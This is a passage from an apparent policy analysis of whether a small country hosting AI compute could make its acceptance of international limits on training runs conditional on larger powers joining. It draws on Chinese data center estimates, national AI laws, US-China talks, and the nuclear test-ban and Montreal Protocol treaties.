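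Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Horinger and counted the cooling units. The number and type of units show how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. One group of buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips, so they left it out. They judged that three of the remaining four buildings were already running, partly because blurred colours in the images showed that fans were turning. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill each building.

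The result is about 105,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B. Each 910C performs about as well as 0.76 of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval.

China has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data center will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though their search could have missed others.

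Horinger is still big enough to matter to any agreement on training. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the site could reach that threshold in about five weeks. Colossus 2 would need less than three days. A country therefore doesn't need a large share of the world's compute to host a very large training run.

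### The rules

The main rules compare as follows:

| | Main binding duties | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None on training; controls on chip exports | Chip exporters | In force |
| California | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 |
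| New York | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Large developers | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Developers that offer models above 10²⁵ operations in the EU | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
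| China | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Public services that could influence opinion | August 2023 |
| Malaysia | Obtain a permit to ship American AI chips | Chip shippers | 2025 |
| UAE | Protect American chips from diversion, under an understanding with Washington | Importers and data centres | 2025 |

Nobody in the table limits the size of a training run or requires a licence to begin one.

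In October 2023 US President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Federal policy is therefore lax on training but strict about which countries can buy the best chips.

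The states have partly filled the gap. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for companies that build data centres worth $10 billion. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, as the payments news site The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called the state's law the first in any state to require annual independent audits.

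The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will pass them. The duty covers models that a developer offers in the EU, wherever it trained them, so a company cannot avoid reporting by moving its chips to Abu Dhabi. A company that keeps its model out of the European market has no duty to report it, and models still in research are largely exempt.

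In July 2026, an EU amendment took effect that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay suggests European governments worry about the burden on their companies, but it left the duties on large models in place.

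China's registration system works much like a licence, because a company cannot launch a chatbot for the general public until the authorities accept its registration. The assessment mainly covers what the chatbot might say, and the rules exempt a company that trains a model but does not offer it to the public. The written rules would therefore let a Chinese laboratory carry out an enormous training run for its own research without registering it. This may change, because in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Those standards could cover training, but the announcement did not settle what they would require.

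Malaysia and the UAE regulate the movement of chips more firmly than the training of models. Malaysia's AI guidelines and the UAE's AI charter, both from 2024, are voluntary. Malaysia introduced its shipping permits under American pressure, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The intercepted shipment was going from one Asian country to another and had been falsely declared as electric components. The seizure shows that Malaysia enforces the rule at least sometimes, although $12.2 million is tiny compared with the $3 billion gap in the trade figures.

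### What the major powers say about international limits

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China had signed, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

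China publicly took the opposite position. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI co-operation, and China published a plan for global AI governance centred on the United Nations. The plan covered safety standards and access for developing countries, but did not propose a cap on training. A government gives up little by supporting an international organisation if that organisation would not restrict the country's own developers.

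The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI risks more directly in 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping, at a summit in Washington in September, agreed on a dialogue about what they decided to call "super intelligence", which was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

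Neither step committed the United States or China to regulate anything. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with almost any rule.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve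 humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

The American position has softened since 2025, at least towards talks with one other government, but none of the announced understandings would stop or slow a training run. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a rule about military decisions covers how armed forces use a model, whatever its size.

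### Whether domestic rules are enough

The United States could do a great deal to limit AI training without a treaty. A federal licence would cover about three quarters of the world's compute, and the government would have to inspect only a few very large companies. It could extend the rule to those companies' data centres abroad. The EU already applies its law to foreign developers that operate in its market, and American export controls affect how many advanced chips other countries can buy. Supporters of domestic rules can also point out that California acted without waiting for China or the US federal government.

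This argument is convincing for disclosure. Publishing a safety framework costs a developer little, so a government can require it alone without much fear of losing the industry. A limit on training would cost much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay lowers the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by about $550 million, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax incentives. A rule that left such a site idle for a year would give developers a stronger reason to build elsewhere than ordinary tax differences do.

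A domestic limit also doesn't cover training runs by foreign developers on foreign chips. China has a much smaller share of the world's compute, but Horinger alone could pass the Californian threshold several times a year. Export controls slow China down, but estimates of smuggling suggest that they don't close the gap in coverage. A government that believes a larger model would give it a military or economic advantage will hesitate to stop its own companies while a rival's companies continue.

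Phillips-Robins and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone and that democracies should adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Their coalition would cover most compute but leave out China. It could make disclosure more uniform, but it would probably not persuade its members to accept a cap on training, because it is partly meant to keep democracies ahead of China.

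### Large hosts and small havens

Most of the centres that the OECD listed in 2000 had little power over the governments pressing them. With AI, the country most able to lead a campaign is the United States, which itself hosts about three quarters of the compute. The unreachable seventh centre in the invented example began with only a seventh of the business. China, the next largest host of compute, is also hard to penalise.

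If the United States asked Malaysia to limit training runs but set no federal limit itself, Malaysia could give the same answer that the Bahamas gave about Switzerland. Malaysia would have a better case, because the United States would be both the competitor it complained about and the government making the demand.

A small country would find it harder to become an AI haven than a tax haven. Nauru's banks needed only a mailbox, but the Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion and needs 170 megawatts for its computers alone. A new data centre takes about two years to build even in the fastest countries, and satellites can see its cooling towers. But a developer who rents computing can send a training job to an existing foreign data centre almost as quickly as a client can move money.

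Small hosts also depend on American chips. As with FATCA, the United States could threaten to cut off Malaysia's supply without accepting the same limits itself.

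## A level-playing-field condition in an AI agreement

A hypothetical small country, Carra, has one large data centre. Its chips have the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, enough to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Governments that have agreed to limit large training runs ask Carra to join them. It would have to register its chips, then admit inspectors, and eventually refuse any training run above an agreed size. The United States, which hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute, has stayed outside the agreement. Carra replies, as the Bahamas did in 2002, that it will act when its competitors do.

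No government has yet negotiated such a clause for AI, so its effects on Carra are inferred from the tax letters and from treaties on other subjects.

### What Carra would give up

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. It sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

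Under the draft, members would register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). They would have 120 days to list the location, type and number of the chips, and would then update the list every 90 days. Before a training run above 10²² operations, officials would get supervised access to the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. If all of Carra's chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would pass the lower limit in under nine minutes and the upper one in about 14 hours.

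The register would do Carra little harm, because a list of serial numbers does not reveal what its customers are doing. Carra would find inspections harder to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments cannot yet rely on chips that meter their own use or on cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Inspectors would therefore have to visit in person, and a developer who did not want foreign officials near its code could rent chips in Texas instead. The cap would end large training runs in Carra, although the data centre could still run existing models.

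Carra therefore has a good argument for making the cap conditional, a weaker one for inspections and hardly any for the register. It might still attach one condition to all three, much as the Bahamas' conditions covered its promises on both information exchange and company records. The other governments could avoid this by putting the register in a separate agreement with no condition.

### Which competitors, and what they must have done

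Carra's comparison group should include the places its customers could go instead. Developers can rent chips almost anywhere, so the United States is a competitor and belongs in the group, even though including it may mean that Carra never has to act.

The trigger also has to specify what a competitor must have done. A signature would be too weak, because training could continue in the competitor's data centres while its legislature considered the treaty. "Equivalent rules" would be too vague, because Carra could always find some difference between its rules and a competitor's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the rules of 20 middle-power jurisdictions covered similar subjects but differed in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea combined a definition based on the model itself with a numerical threshold.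 Carra would have fewer grounds to object if the trigger were a completed register of all clusters above a stated size.

Carra could make its duty depend on every major power, here the United States and China, or on a share of the world's compute, such as two thirds. Epoch AI's estimates give China about 10%, which leaves 18% for everyone else:

| Members of the agreement | Share of compute | Every major power has joined | Two thirds of compute |
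|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | No | No |
| Everyone except China | 90% | No | Yes |
| The United States and China only | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| The United States only | 72% | No | Yes |

Under the share condition, China can no longer keep Carra waiting by staying outside the agreement, but the United States can do so under either version. Any threshold above 28% has the same result, while a lower one would bind Carra when most of its competition was still free to train.

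The share condition could also be met too easily, since the United States would satisfy it alone. Carra could prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of members. It could also count only the compute outside the United States and set the threshold at half. The condition could then be met without China if countries with nearly four fifths of the remaining compute joined. This would protect Carra from losing customers to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not to US states such as Texas. Singapore accepted a similar risk when it adopted the CRS after naming four rival centres but not New York.

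Members' share of compute is also hard to measure. American companies own some of the compute in other countries, so the clause would have to specify whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million. Nobody could say with confidence that members had reached two thirds until most countries had registered their chips, which is another reason to keep the register free of conditions.

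### The test-ban treaty and its 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026), the treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its annex has ratified it. The annex lists 44 states, all with nuclear technology.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, but only 35 from the list. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States are missing. India had objected before the treaty opened for signature. *History of the Treaty*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), records that India refused to support the final draft mainly because of the rule on entry into force,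 which it considered unprecedented. The negotiators kept India on the list anyway, which gave it a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

A long list can also become harder to complete. When Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) reported on the treaty, eight states on its list had not ratified it. Russia had, but it revoked its ratification in 2023. Some of the eight may be waiting for one another, much as Monaco and Luxembourg did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, has published the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. But the US Senate refused its consent in October 1999, and no other country has been able to change that.

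The treaty is good evidence against letting each of many named states block everyone else, but weaker evidence that this rule caused the refusals. The nine missing countries have security reasons for keeping the option to test, and the treaty would not have bound them if it had taken effect without them. It would still have given its members the right to on-site inspections.

States took some steps without waiting for the test-ban treaty to take effect. The United States decided in 1992 to forgo full-scale nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association, and the signatories set up a commission in Vienna to prepare for the treaty. The commission's report on its work in 2025 still describes entry into force as a central priority (CTBTO, 2026). Carra could likewise build a register while its condition remained unmet. If the condition covered only the United States and China, its list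 would be much shorter than the test ban's, but both countries are among the treaty's nine holdouts.

### The Montreal Protocol and trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications, and the ratifying countries had to account for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986, according to a United Nations treaty record on Qanoon.om. No particular country had to ratify. The condition was met in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989.

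Members then restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The original text, which East Germany printed in its Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), gave them a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A member that produced 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-member would then be counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80. To stay under its limit, it had to use less at home or stop the sales. A later amendment, available from the University of Oregon, also banned exports of one chemical, the pesticide methyl bromide, to non-members.

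Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade rules probably helped, because each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. In the example of the six tax centres, the centres had the opposite incentive, because the last one to stay secret got all the business.

A similar rule for AI could count chips that a member sells to a non-member towards the member's own compute limit. If South Korea were a member and Carra were not, Korean companies that wanted to build in Carra would then have a reason to want Carra to join the agreement.

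But the Montreal Protocol also spread for reasons other than its trade rules. Companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, poorer countries received extra time and money, and the United States was a member from the start. The protocol therefore supports using a share of the market as a trigger and making it costly to stay outside, but it does not show that a group without the largest host could do the same. An AI agreement without the United States would cover at most 28% of the compute. Its members might have more influence than that figure suggests if they included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make essential parts of the chips or the machines that produce them.

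### Who decides that the condition is met

The Bahamas judged its competitors itself, and Luxembourg could veto the finding that its condition was satisfied. Carra would like either power. The other members would want someone else to decide, because Carra could otherwise postpone its duties whenever it found a fault in a competitor's register.

MIRI's draft gives the decision to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and can act only by consensus. A member accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself, after which the accuser could take the case to the council. If Carra complained that China had left a data centre off its register, the council could do nothing unless China agreed. The council would therefore be a poor judge of whether the two countries had met Carra's condition. Scher and colleagues defend its small size on the grounds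 that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small group can respond quickly.

In an earlier proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, after examining their rules and their capacity to enforce them. The Organization would be modelled on the bodies that audit countries on aviation, shipping and money laundering. Carra's trigger could then be the certification of certain competitors, which everyone could check. The Organization would also inspect companies directly for governments that could not afford their own inspectors. Trager and colleagues expect this to create "a more level playing field", because the same inspectors would apply similar standards in different countries.

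Certification would give a clear verdict, unlike the OECD's survey of 82 economies, but it would not guarantee equal treatment. The Global Forum criticised American rules on company owners without lowering the country's rating, and an AI organisation might be just as reluctant to fail its most powerful member.

The clause should also say what happens if the judge does not rule. If the condition then counts as unmet, one country can exempt Carra from its duties by blocking a decision. The clause could instead treat the condition as met after 90 days without a ruling, but Carra may then have to act before its competitors do. Carra would probably object, though it could accept this rule more easily for inspections than for the cap.

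### Equal sanctions

The Bahamas asked the OECD's members to impose the same sanctions on everyone who failed to comply. If Carra made the same request, equal sanctions might mean cutting itself off from American technology.

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Members might have to write these bans into law to be certified themselves. A government would then have to act to avoid applying sanctions, whereas the OECD's members could avoid applying them by doing nothing. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, suggests that a few major players could start such a system. But if the United States stayed outside, Carra would have to stop buying American AI services, which many of its businesses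 would presumably use. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key market left, others could follow.

MIRI's draft would also treat all outsiders alike on paper. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to non-members. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack projects trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the country responsible had joined. These threats would be credible against Carra. But refusing to sell the United States chips that American companies design would achieve little, and military action against it could start a war between nuclear powers.

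In a post on the website LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to attract non-members by offering access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses, and to pressure them with import bans and sanctions. The team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China, an argument that applies to Carra but not to the United States.

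Another proposal on LessWrong, by eva b and co-authors, considers the possibility that superpowers may not join. Middle powers would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. Dutch and South Korean suppliers would give such a coalition real influence over the production of new chips. But American data centres could keep using the chips they already have, and the United States could retaliate against a country like Carra long before it ran short of chips.

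Carra could ask for less, such as a promise that members won't punish it for anything they tolerate from the United States. This would be fair to Carra, but the OECD made a similar promise in 2001, which weakened its threat against the havens. If members of an AI agreement made the same promise, they would have little left with which to persuade Carra.

### Expiry and exit

Article 10 of the EU's Savings Directive had no final date, so Luxembourg could wait for as long as its condition was unmet. An expiry date on either the condition or the cap would prevent this. If Carra's condition expired after two years, Carra would then have to accept the cap whatever the United States had done. Alternatively, Carra could accept the cap now for two years and be free of it afterwards unless the United States had joined. Both versions limit the wait, but only the temporary cap produces some compliance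 at the start.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement to limit training might end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely raising the limit. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Nobody can dispute when a fixed date arrives, but developers who expect the agreement to end can prepare for that day, for instance by getting ready to expand, and might start very large training runs as soon as it comes.

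The terms for leaving matter as much as the end date. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that if an outsider obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre, members would be free to respond before it was ready. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a leading AI facility in around four.

MIRI's draft requires a country that leaves to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters to the coalition's control or make them permanently unusable. Carra could lose its only data centre by leaving, so it would insist that the United States join first. Under Finke's four-month notice period, Carra could join now and leave if the Americans expanded at its expense. An easy exit can replace a level-playing-field condition, but it also makes the agreement less dependable for everyone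 else.

Carra would need to write the level-playing-field condition into the agreement, because it could not count on general treaty law to let it withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members might qualify. But if the outsider were the United States, which was already ahead and had openly refused to join, Carra would have trouble arguing that the American lead was unforeseen.

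### Pressure from a power that stays outside

The United States could also ask Carra for a register without joining the agreement, using chip sales as leverage, as it used payments to foreign banks under FATCA. It could allow sales of Nvidia's chips only if Carra reported where they were and let American officials in. Malaysia's shipping permits and the UAE's promise to protect American chips suggest that such pressure can work.

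Cutting off Carra's chip supply would work more slowly than FATCA's 30% tax, because Carra's existing chips would continue to run. If a fifth of them wore out or became obsolete each year, Carra would have the equivalent of 40,000 H100s left after one year and 30,000 after two, while its competitors bought better chips. Carra could look for chips in China, but Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. For now, the United States could probably obtain a register from most small hosts.

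It would have more trouble with a cap. Carra's officials would be stopping training runs at home while American companies ran larger ones, and they might enforce the rule half-heartedly. Other governments could reasonably suspect that the United States was protecting its own developers. Trager and colleagues expect controversy if a leading state makes access to chips depend on its own monitoring of foreign companies. They add that this could weaken an international system, because a certificate is worth less to a country that must satisfy the Americans separately.

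The tax record suggests that this loss of legitimacy would be real but would not necessarily make an agreement fail. Governments accepted FATCA despite its unequal terms, and it later made the CRS cheaper to adopt. An American chip register might likewise make an international one cheaper to adopt if it used a common format and Carra could share the data with other governments. However, under the CRS centres were asked to report on their customers, whereas under a cap Carra would be asked to give up a business that the United States kept.

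### Where the tax comparison fails

A large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a bank account. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s by looking for features such as power lines and waste heat. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. It would therefore be easier for other countries to check Carra's register, and for Carra to check whether a competitor was building a new site, than it was for France to find out what a Jersey bank knew.

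Chips are also far easier to control than secrecy, which any parliament can create. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate memory chips. Governments that control these companies could stop a new AI haven from growing, even if they could not persuade it to change its laws.

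AI services cross borders more easily than chips do. A company in Carra could sell answers from a powerful model to customers worldwide. Members could ban such services at home, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. If the company published its model for anyone to download, a later import ban would have very little effect.

The largest difference may be the harm one outsider can do. If five of six equally large tax havens open up and their clients stay, governments can see most of the hidden money. If five of six AI developers stop but the sixth builds something that kills everyone, the restraint of the other five has achieved nothing. The MIRI team holds this view, which counts against relying on a share of compute. Ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so each country that cuts back helps. On MIRI's view,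 90% coverage of AI might only gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before others did.

If they are right, the other members cannot safely let Carra wait, but Carra can say that its restraint does little good while the United States continues. Many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10% than to 100%. For less extreme dangers, such as criminals using AI for fraud, each additional country that applies the rules probably does some good, so the comparison with tax is stronger.

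An AI standard would also go out of date faster than a tax standard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that occupies all of Carra's 50,000 chips today would need about 5,600 in two years. Many more countries could then host it, including some that Carra had no reason to name when it wrote its condition.
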